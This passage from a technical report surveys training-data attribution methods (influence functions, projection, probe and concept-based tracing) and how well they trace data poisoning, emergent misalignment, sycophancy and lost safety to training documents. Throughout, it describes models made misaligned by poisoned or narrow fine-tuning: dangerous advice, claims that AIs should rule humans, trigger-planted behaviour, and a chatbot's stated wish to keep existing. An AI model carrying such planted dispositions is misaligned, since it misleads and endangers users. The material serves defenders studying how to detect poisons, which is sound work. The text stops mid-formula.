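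To make the curvature manageable, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and so ignores interactions between layers. It builds a layer's curvature from one small matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, then corrects the strength of each combined input-output direction. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this means storing about 48 million numbers instead of 256 trillion. The approximation let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they left out the attention layers, which relate words to one another.

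The documents' gradients are then the main obstacle, because each has as many entries as the model has parameters. Calculating them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that a document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so a defender could calculate it once and reuse it, but would have to compress it for storage.

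### Cheaper versions and what each gives up

TracIn, from 2020, leaves out the curvature. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified form in which the score is the dot product of the two gradients, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The French and Icelandic documents would then both score 1, because the dot product ignores how many other documents support each parameter. The original TracIn adds up dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the developer kept the checkpoints, it can therefore detect a document that mattered early but has little effect on the finished model.

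Random projection shortens a gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which makes each entry of the result a random mixture of all the original entries. Gradients that were similar stay similar on average. TRAK applies one matrix to the whole gradient and estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients of the training documents. For the layer above, with 16 million parameters, shortening the gradient to 1,024 numbers takes a matrix of about 16 billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which uses two small matrices instead. One shortens the layer's 4,000 inputs to 32 numbers and the other does the same for its outputs, which gives a 32-by-32 table. Together the two matrices have only 256,000 entries.

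Projection adds noise to the dot products. Two unrelated gradients of length 1 have a dot product of zero, but after one dense projection to 1,024 numbers it is typically off by about 0.03. This error hardly affects a document that scores 0.5, but it is much larger than a score of 0.001. A wider projection reduces the noise but takes more storage.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) compresses the gradients further. A layer's gradient is a sum of simple patterns, one for each token, and a few patterns often account for most of it. LoRIF keeps only the strongest pattern and stores it as one column and one row, so a 32-by-32 table takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Li and colleagues found that using extra storage for a wider projection helped more than using it to keep more patterns. Keeping only one pattern could make a slant harder to trace, because the strongest pattern in an answer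 about engineering may reflect the topic, and the faint preference may lie in a pattern that LoRIF discards.

LoRIF also keeps only the strongest curvature directions and treats the rest as if they had no curvature beyond the damping. In the example, keeping only the French direction would raise the Icelandic document's influence from 5 back to 10. So directions that few documents constrain regain the weight they lost to damping, as does any noise in them.

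Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF to filter a fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples for data that weaken a model's safety. They used only the last four blocks of the network and dropped the curvature, reasoning that they needed to rank the examples, not estimate their effects. That reasoning doesn't hold in general. Dropping the curvature turned a ninefold difference into a tie in the example, and in Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, plain dot products without the curvature predicted the results of retraining much less well. Dropping it may matter less for removing a fifth of the data, as Reddy and colleagues planned to do, than for finding 250 documents.

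*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses TrackStar, a method built for pretraining, to search all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned from. TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size during training, so that a few extreme parameters don't dominate. It then projects the gradient to a list of 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction, and scales the result to length 1. The score is the dot product of two such lists, which is their cosine similarity. Scaling to length 1 improved the results greatly, but the score no longer estimates how much removing a passage would change the model.

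Chang and colleagues estimated TrackStar's curvature correction partly from the queries themselves, to play down whatever the queries had in common. Their queries were facts in sentence templates such as "is located in the following country", so the shared part was mostly the template. When the queries all show a disposition, the shared part includes that disposition, so the same method could suppress the signal a defender wants to trace. The defender would do better to estimate the correction from similar outputs that don't show the disposition.

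| Version | What it compares | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Full gradients, with simplified curvature for each layer | Interactions between layers; reusable document gradients |
| TracIn | Full gradients, at one or more checkpoints | Curvature |
| TRAK and LoGra | Randomly shortened gradients, with curvature estimated from them | Precision on small scores |
| LoRIF | The strongest pattern in each shortened gradient | Weaker patterns; weaker curvature directions |
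| TrackStar | Shortened and corrected gradients, all scaled to length 1 | The size of the effect; much of what the queries share |

### Turning a disposition into a query

The formula works for any single number f that a defender can compute from the model and that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of one completion given one prompt. A disposition shows across many prompts, so a single completion represents it poorly. For example, the gradient for "My favourite president is Ronald Reagan" reflects Reagan, presidents, favourites and the grammar of the sentence.

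The simplest remedy is to average over a set of outputs. Reddy and colleagues did this for models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They asked each model open questions unrelated to programming, had a stronger model keep only the clearly harmful answers, and scored each training example by its average similarity to those answers. Averaging keeps what the outputs share, and averaging 50 outputs shrinks the rest about sevenfold if it varies independently from one output to the next. The outputs should come from the suspect model itself, because Reddy and colleagues found that gradients for one model's answers don't always carry over to another's. If the disposition has a trigger, every prompt needs to include it.

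Fifty answers about favourites also share their format and their subject. To cancel these, the defender can use a contrast, which subtracts the outputs that lack the disposition:

f = average log-probability of outputs that show it − average log-probability of outputs that don't

According to Reddy and colleagues, He and colleagues used a query of this kind in 2024, taking each example's similarity to harmful answers and subtracting its similarity to refusals of the same requests. For the Reagan model, the natural comparison is the earlier model's answers to the same prompts. But carelessly chosen comparison answers add a signal of their own. If every comparison answer is "Abraham Lincoln", documents about Lincoln will get large negative scores, and the ranking will depend partly on how much the corpus has to do with Lincoln. Using several different comparison answers makes this less likely.

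The query can also be a direction in the model's activations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a list of numbers, v, that points towards a concept such as "evil". It can come from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder feature. They then measure how strongly the activations a(x) for some text x point that way:

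f = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. In one example, a model's answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The standard query led to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the "evil" direction led to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also tested versions that use no gradients and so need less compute. One scores a training example by how much further its answer points along v than the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, scores only the example's activations along v. These methods did well when the training data resembled the concept and poorly when it didn't, as with the flawed school mathematics that made a model more "evil". For an aggregate-only poison, the vector filter is another form of pointwise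 detection. It measures how much each document expresses the concept, and each one expresses almost nothing, so a defender facing such a poison needs the gradients.

The best query depends on how widely the sources are spread. One output may be enough if a few documents state the behaviour outright. When the sources are dispersed, a contrast over many outputs is the safest start, because it requires the fewest assumptions about what the documents have in common. A direction works better when the model expresses an attitude or a character in many different words, as the model trained on the Hitler answers does. However, v may capture the wrong thing. A direction built from answers that praise Reagan may represent only Reagan himself, and it will then rank biographies of him above the poison, which never mentions him.

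Running more than one kind of query is a useful check if the kinds really differ. Kowal and colleagues found that direction-based methods mostly agreed with each other more than with standard influence functions, so agreement between two direction-based methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the wrong documents reach the top

Rankings favour documents that are worded like the query, and the arithmetic shows why. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, write the dot product of two gradients in one layer as a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each text:

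sum over t and s of (a_t · a_s) × (g_t · g_s)

Here a_t is the layer's input at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The first product is large when the two texts have similar words in similar contexts. The second is large when training would correct the layer's output in similar ways, often because the same word comes next. A document therefore scores highly when similar words in both texts lead to the same next word.

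Grosse and colleagues saw this when they traced a chatbot's statement that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the query but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared a theme with the query, such as one in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew. Large models may therefore suffer less from this problem. However, Grosse and colleagues also found that a text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. No document in the Hitler set contains Hitler's name, so none trains the model to write it. If the query is the answer "Hitler" to the question "Who are you?", those documents may score close to zero. A query made of other things the model says in the same character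 should work better for these documents.

Some of this favouritism reflects real influence. Chang and colleagues traced their model's correct statement that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a politics professor in California. They suggest that a model that doesn't know a person may guess from the name, in which case the passage did help. Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. For the Reagan query, the equivalent is a list full of documents that mention Reagan, which may really support the answer but are not the poison.

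Averages, contrasts and directions all reduce the effect of wording. A defender should also not search only documents that share words with the query, even to save time, because this would discard a poison from which someone has removed every mention of the target. Grosse and colleagues tried such a filter, keeping the 10,000 best matches for each query, and warned that it biases the results.

A document's length also distorts its score, and the direction depends on how the method combines the tokens' gradients. Suppose these gradients are unrelated and similar in size. If the method adds them up, a text of 2,000 tokens has a gradient about ten times as long as a text of 20, so long texts tend to rank highest. Before scaling the gradients, Chang and colleagues found many long, irrelevant passages at the top of the ranking. If the method averages them instead, the short text's gradient is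 about ten times as long. *LESS* (2024), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, reports that short examples then score much too high.

High-loss documents can also score highly without having caused the disposition. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token's gradient under the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token predicted with 99% confidence has a factor of 0.01, and one predicted with 50% confidence has 0.5. Garbled, mislabelled or odd text therefore has large gradients, and text the model has learned well has almost none. *TAKE* (2026), a method for condensing text datasets, describes the same bias in scores computed only from the final model. This bias is especially bad for a defender, because a poison that worked is text the model has learned well.

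The usual way to correct for gradient length and loss is to scale every gradient to length 1, as TrackStar does. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) applies the idea to poisoning. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) tests it on handwritten digits and finds that a mislabelled digit could count as strong support for recognising a 5 without scaling, while the top three supporting examples with scaling were genuine 5s in similar handwriting. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes relative influence, a variant for influence functions that also accounts for the curvature when scaling the scores but takes more computation.

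Yu and colleagues correct each token instead. They replace the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient points the same way but lacks the factor 1 − p. In one case, this change moved a document that taught the relevant rule from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. They then average only a document's highest-scoring tokens, because the evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. This second step works better for poisons made of scattered facts than for slants. When a preference slightly affects a whole answer, no small group of tokens contains most of the evidence, so the defender should probably change the loss but keep every token.

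### Adding up scores over groups

Even with all these corrections, the top of the list is the wrong place to look for an aggregate-only poison. Suppose a model has one parameter, its general warmth towards a country. It learns from 950 clean documents, whose ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and from 50 slanted ones, each rated 6. Training sets the parameter to the average rating, 5.05. Each slanted document has an influence of 6 − 5.05 = 0.95, and removing it would lower the parameter by about 0.001. About 290 clean documents are rated above 6, so they all rank above the 50 slanted ones.

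The 50 scores sum to a predicted drop of 0.0475 in the parameter if the group is removed, and the true drop is 0.05. A random group of 50 clean documents would have a total near zero, and the slanted group's total is about 3.5 standard deviations higher. This is the earlier pooling calculation with influence in place of a theme score. The same limits apply, but the score no longer depends on anyone recognising a theme. Summing also reduces the noise from random projection, which largely cancels across unrelated documents.

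Any of the groupings described earlier will work. Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they shared, which also gave each group a readable name, and added up the influence within each group. When they removed the most influential groups instead of single examples, the "evil" direction again worked better as a query than a single output did.

A few documents with extreme scores can dominate a total. Grosse and colleagues found that influence has a heavy tail, with some scores far above the rest, although the total was spread over many texts. Comparing average ranks or capping the largest scores would make the result depend less on any one document. Only unscaled scores can be summed to estimate the effect of removing a group, but long and high-loss texts distort them. Scores scaled to length 1 are better for deciding which groups stand out.

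Adding up scores fails completely if all ten Icelandic documents are poison, each rated 9. Training then sets the Icelandic parameter to exactly 9, so the model predicts every document perfectly. Each gradient is zero, so the influences and their sum are also zero, even though these documents are the only reason for the model's warmth towards Iceland. The slanted documents in the previous example had a measurable influence only because clean documents pulled the parameter the other way.

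A poison with a trigger is close to the Icelandic case, because clean documents do little to counteract its effect on the model. Real models rarely fit their data perfectly, so the scores would shrink but not reach zero. The best remedy is to calculate the scores at an earlier checkpoint as well. Before the model had learned about Iceland, when its prediction was still 5, each of the ten documents had a gradient of −4 for that parameter. For this kind of poison, saved checkpoints are probably more useful than a better approximation of the curvature.

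A sum also treats each document as if it acted alone. Min, Chen and Li (2026) point out in *GRASP* that this assumption fails when documents repeat or complete one another. A high total therefore makes a group a candidate for a retraining test but does not establish that the group is the cause.

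## How well tracing finds the data responsible

Researchers often test attribution methods on emergent misalignment. In this phenomenon, a model fine-tuned on data with a narrow fault, such as code with security holes, starts to misbehave broadly, for example by giving dangerous advice or saying that AIs should rule humans. This data doesn't resemble the misbehavior, so a method that only matches wording should fail.

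In emergent misalignment, the researchers know which training examples are bad, so they can check whether a tracing method finds them. But it is not an aggregate-only poison, because each example is faulty and a programmer could spot the security hole.

Success in these tests can mean that a method ranks known bad examples above similar clean ones, or that removing data based on its ranking makes a retrained model misbehave less. A defender who suspects a poison needs more than this, because they have to find unknown bad documents in a large, mostly clean corpus.

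### Ranking known bad data above clean data

Reddy and colleagues studied two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure coding answers. For each model, they scored each of these answers and each of 6,000 closely matched secure ones by its average gradient similarity to the model's harmful answers, as described earlier.

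The measure was AUC (area under the curve), the same as the AUROC used earlier for forecasts. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so chance gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for the Mistral model and 0.604 for the Qwen model.

Even with the higher AUC, 0.865, an investigator would have a long list to search. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average insecure example scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average secure one, and about 6% of secure examples score higher still. At that rate, about 59,000 of a million clean documents would score above a typical poisoned one. With an AUC of 0.604, the gap would be only 0.37 standard deviations, and about 355,000 clean documents would score higher.

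Summing scores over groups of documents helps here, as it did with theme scores. At the earlier threshold of 5.3 standard deviations, an all-poison group would need about 12 documents to stand out at the higher AUC and about 200 at the lower one. These are best-case figures that hold only if the scores are independent and clean groups differ only by chance.

The signal appeared only after the models were trained on insecure code. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with the models from before this training, the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. A defender could not have used this ranking with the original model to screen the data before training.

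The signal also depended on which model's harmful answers served as the query. The Mistral model did almost as well with the Qwen model's answers as with its own (AUC 0.832), but the Qwen model's AUC fell to 0.247 with the Mistral model's answers. At that AUC, the secure example scored higher about three times in four, so a defender using this ranking would have removed mostly secure code.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee that a method finds the examples that do the most damage. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, while influence scores with EK-FAC curvature reached 0.917. Yet removing the fifth of the data with the highest influence scores produced slightly less misaligned models than removing the fifth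 that WildGuard rated most harmful.

WildGuard classifies one example at a time, which was enough to find the bad data here but would not be for a poison that shows only across many documents.

### Removing the traced data and retraining

In their main experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice with no good advice mixed in. About 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They traced this misalignment to the training examples with a contrast query, which weighted each answer by how much better or worse it was than the model's other answers to the same question. They then removed part of the data and retrained, 12 times for each version.

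Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The whole influence ranking was informative. In runs that each used one tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

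Gradient similarity without the curvature did nearly as well as EK-FAC in these tests. This supports Reddy and colleagues' decision to leave the curvature out, at least for choosing which data to remove from a fine-tuning set.

For a defender trying to remove the behaviour, though, 40% is a poor result. A random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full misalignment rate. A filter that caught 95% of such a poison could therefore leave the behaviour in place if little clean data remained to dilute the rest.

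Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the examples were bad: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They compared standard influence functions with their own method, Concept Influence, which uses a direction in the model's activations as the query. A language model scored how "evil" a Qwen model was on a scale from 0 to 100. For this score, Concept Influence gave the most useful ranking on all four datasets. Removing its highest-ranked examples lowered the score, and keeping only those examples raised it. On insecure code, the full dataset produced a score of about 1, while a small subset chosen by influence produced a score of about 10.

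Concept Influence is no faster than standard influence functions. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for the standard method, not counting the curvature calculation that both need. The two methods that don't use gradients were much faster. Projection difference, which compares each training answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt, took 142 seconds. The vector filter, a probe that scores only the training answer's activations, took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of Concept Influence's time.

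Projection difference, a fast method, was the best at tracing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) for the Qwen model on the opinions and medical advice. But on the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter, another fast method, sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. A defender usually can't tell in advance whether a poison resembles its effect, so a failed search with a fast method is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

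### Removing data that nobody labelled

Reddy and colleagues also applied their method to Tulu 3, a real fine-tuning set. Nobody had poisoned it, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when no example looks harmful. They scored its 939,343 examples by gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset and removed the 20% with the highest scores. They then retrained four small models and attacked each one by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

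| Data removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% rated least safe by a language model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% chosen by an older gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% chosen by Reddy and colleagues' method | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

On the Qwen model, attack success fell by 10.7 percentage points, or 22% of its original level. The filter helped less, by 3 to 7 points, against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. The models kept most of their abilities. Using a language-model judge to pick out unsafe examples for removal worked hardly better than removing examples at random, which fits the view that the responsible examples look harmless.

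This is good evidence that gradients carry information that content doesn't, but weak evidence that the method found the examples responsible for the attack, because the researchers removed about 188,000 examples and many were probably harmless. Attack success on Llama 3.2 1B fell steadily as they removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the data, but at 40% it returned to 39.0%, as high as with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues think that by then the filter was removing data that supports safety.

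The filter may have started removing such data earlier. It removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets built around harmful requests, including at least one plain refusal to help with a crime, probably because a refusal shares its subject with the unsafe answers in the query. The researchers also found that the removed mathematics examples more often contained error messages from failed code, but they stress that these patterns don't show what caused the loss of safety.

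Probe-based attribution has worked on real data in another case. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri studied a version of OLMo 2 7B that had learned, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse. They took questions that brought out the behaviour, averaged the difference between the model's activations before and after this training, and used the resulting direction to find the training examples responsible. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than they achieved with gradient-based methods or a language-model judge.

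Goodfire also traced a loss of safety to individual examples in the preference data from Dolci and Tulu 3 that the models were trained on. Many of these examples used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer. Training on corrected data made the models safer and more capable.

### When no small set of documents is responsible

The same probe-based method failed when Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied it to sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They checked which layer of the network gave the direction with the most effect on sycophancy, then removed 60,000 examples, twice as many as Xiao and Aranguri had. The retrained model was as sycophantic as before. They conclude that the cause is spread thinly across the data.

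Of these results, this one is the most relevant to aggregate-only poisons. An attribution method should produce much the same output for a slant that comes from thousands of harmless answers, with no short list of examples whose removal would help.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar failure over a wider range of behaviours and methods. The researchers picked behaviours that OLMo models acquire in fine-tuning and ranked the training data with language-model judges, probes and gradient methods including EK-FAC. On most behaviours, no method did better than removing data at random. For example, removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less, though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern".

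The methods seem to have been sound. When the same researchers mixed examples that cause emergent misalignment into harmless data, several of the methods found them, and the language-model judge did best. The researchers also found that training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the assistant-like behaviours. This suggests that fine-tuning often brings out habits the model already had from pretraining. If so, searching the fine-tuning set for the source of such a habit won't help, and a defender who finds nothing there should consider earlier stages of training.

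### What makes an example influential

If influential examples shared a recognisable property, a defender could search for it directly. Paulo and colleagues looked for one but found none that was convincing. They had a language model rate each piece of bad advice for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and overconfident, but the link was only moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by influence. An example's length and how badly the model predicted it were even less useful.

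Some differences are visible in the examples. One of the most influential told a mobile developer to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. One of the least influential recommended beginner-level Excel classes to an analyst with nine years of experience. A reader might well guess which advice is worse, but the ratings show that such guesses explain only part of the ranking.

Rankings of which training examples matter also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings from several Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. For bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6, where 1 means the same order. For career and education advice, some pairs had negative correlations. Correlations between two training runs of the same model were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from other models usually had a weaker effect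 than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. A company that cannot compute gradients on the suspect model can use a ranking from a similar one, but will probably lose some accuracy.

By contrast, when Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, scores from a single small Qwen model helped models from three families. The researchers suggest that models share the signal left by a general loss of safety more widely than they share the indirect link between insecure code and harmful advice.

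The choice of method is another source of disagreement. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view of which data mattered, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want. An investigator should therefore choose the method before looking at the results, or report results from several methods.

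Emergent misalignment may also be an easier test of tracing than it seems. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's activations predict where the harm will appear. The closer a test prompt was to the centre of the training data, the more evil the model's answer after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format while keeping the content, for example by recasting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The harm is therefore more closely related to the training data than it looks to a reader, and a gradient method may benefit from this. A poison whose effect lies further from its data could be harder to trace, although by the same finding its effect might also be weaker.

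### Tracing to a stand-in for the pretraining data

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders sometimes search a similar corpus instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for four open models. The researchers started from the theory that a model learns the features of harmful characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those features.

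Researchers compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice and listed the sparse autoencoder features that differed most. They then tested the likely causes of misalignment by artificially strengthening those features. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that responds to attempts to make a chatbot "evil" made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice had made at most 35% misaligned.

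To see where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how active each feature was on average. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political opinion posts. For features linked to sarcasm, the top documents shared a mocking tone but not a subject.

They then fine-tuned the models on the top documents. Training on the raw text strengthened the matching feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the human-written documents did not make the models reliably misaligned. Even after Llama 3.1 8B wrote a matching prompt for each document and GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the text, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced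 a rate of 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% at the same setting. So the content mattered, but so did the format or the model-written phrasing, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those two.

The theory behind the search is also disputed. Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a change of character, because models they instructed to act evil did not show the pattern of greater harm near the training data.

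A stand-in corpus can suggest what kind of text a feature responds to, but it cannot show that a particular document was in the model's training data or helped to create the feature. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that the direct test, adding or removing such documents during pretraining, required more computing power than they had.

The stand-in may also contain none of the poison. If someone planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, a random sample of a million would contain 0.25 of them on average, and about 78% of such samples would contain none. Like the vector filter, the ranking is a form of pointwise detection, so it would miss an aggregate-only poison.

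### Tracing behaviour learned by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The training data are the model's own answers, called rollouts, so there is no fixed corpus to search, and tracing is possible only if the developer saves the rollouts.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a testing tool called BehaviorTrace to evaluate tracing in this setting. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was to write one made-up word when another appeared in the prompt, by giving extra reward to some of the early rollouts, about 9% of the total. There was a real cause for tracing to find, because in a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts weakened the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage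 points, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing.

Within the period when learning took place, every attribution method scored within three percentage points of chance at finding the rollouts responsible for the behaviour. Without that restriction, about 38% to 42% of the rollouts the methods ranked highest were responsible, against 9% by chance. But a control that ranked rollouts only by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, scored 39% to 42%. The control scored this high because the training algorithm learns only when the rollouts for a prompt get different rewards. The extra reward created such differences, so the control was detecting where any learning had happened.

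Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout and corrected for the rollout's fluency, because fluency alone had predicted the behaviour at least as well as the gradients had. The table gives the AUC for three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

| Ranking by | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

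The gradient's direction appeared to identify the responsible rollouts in the second run but not in the first, so a researcher who did only one run would reach a conclusion that depended on which run it was. Even with the same trained model, a fresh sample of rollouts changed the second run's 0.62 to 0.53. How often the behaviour appeared also varied, from 40% to 100% of test prompts.

In all three runs, the gradient of the made-up word pointed in the same direction as the behaviour, as long as Nautiyal measured the behaviour where the word occurred in real answers. In a whole rollout, the many ordinary words drown out this signal. Scoring short passages may therefore work better for a poison with a trigger, but it would not help with a slant that affects every sentence a little.

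The experiment covers one small model, one training algorithm and one artificial word, so it doesn't show that tracing fails in reinforcement learning generally. Its controls, especially the ranking by gradient size, are still worth using in other settings. Paulo and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because their simpler method compared only the directions of gradients, and they confirmed the rankings by retraining.

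### Finding an unknown poison in a clean corpus

Some studies have traced poisons that an attacker would want to hide. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, looked for planted examples in fine-tuning sets for models that summarise documents. They picked out the examples with the greatest influence, then checked them for signs such as a negative summary of a positive document. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Their method assumes that an effective poison needs examples with unusually high influence, but an aggregate-only poison can work without them, as the earlier example of the 50 slanted documents showed.

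The table shows how much bad data each test contained and what the researchers did with it.

| Test | Share of the data that was bad | Ranked known bad data? | Removed traced data and retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | 50% | yes | no |
| Reddy and colleagues, Tulu 3 | unknown | no | yes |
| Paulo and colleagues | 50% or 100% | yes, at 50% | yes |
| Kowal and colleagues, four datasets | 50% | yes | yes |
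| Blank and colleagues, sycophancy | unknown | no | yes, without effect |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | 2.5% to 50% | yes | no, they reversed the training instead |
| Nautiyal | about 9% | yes | no, only the known bad rollouts |

None of these tests resembles a search for 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus, where even an accurate filter would flag mostly harmless documents.

In all of these tests, the researchers also knew which behaviour they were tracing. A real defender has to learn this from an audit, which may reveal only part of the disposition. But when Paulo and colleagues built the query from half of their test questions, or from one type of question, the ranking worked almost as well on the rest. A defender may therefore be able to trace a broad disposition from a few of its symptoms, as long as the symptoms are real.

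Developers have sometimes traced a behaviour they noticed in their own models to training data. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information drawn from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Details from a story are distinctive, so they were probably much easier to search for than a general slant would have been.

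In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues came closer to a search without hints. They trained a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to give hostile replies when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they compared the model's features before and after this training to find the new ones, then ranked the training examples by their influence on them. The method needed no information about the tag or the hostile replies. It scored up to 0.946 on a measure that reaches 1 only when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one.

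Each poisoned example contained both the tag and a hostile reply, so anyone reading the top of the list would have understood the poison immediately. The approach would be worth trying on a poison made of harmless documents, because it starts from what changed inside the model and doesn't need an audit to find the behaviour first.

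## Testing whether a suspected group of documents acts together

Searching a corpus and tracing a disposition both produce a group of documents that may be responsible. Retraining tests the group directly, but each run takes time and computing power, so defenders usually add up the documents' attribution scores first. That sum assumes each document acts independently, but the documents in an aggregate-only poison may act together.

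### When single effects don't add up

Suppose one document teaches a chatbot that it shares the tastes of an invented character called Orla, and another states that Orla loves Norwegian cheese. Let a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how firmly the model has learned each fact, and let its preference for Norwegian cheese be f = a·b. Training on either document alone leaves f at 0, because the other factor is still 0, but training on both raises f to 1.

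Influence scores depend on the slopes of f, which are b with respect to a and a with respect to b. In a model that has learned neither fact, both slopes are 0, so both documents score 0. In a model that has learned both, both slopes are 1, so the scores predict that removing the pair would lower f by 2, although f can fall by only 1.

Documents that repeat each other cause a different error. If either document alone were enough to create the preference, f would be a + b − a·b. Both slopes would be 0 in the trained model, and removing only one document would change nothing, but removing both would lower f from 1 to 0.

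### Correcting the sum

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for such interactions. Let u_i stand for H⁻¹·∇L(z_i), which gives the direction in which removing document i moves the parameters, and let u_S be the total of these over a group S. In a corpus of n documents, removing the group changes f by about

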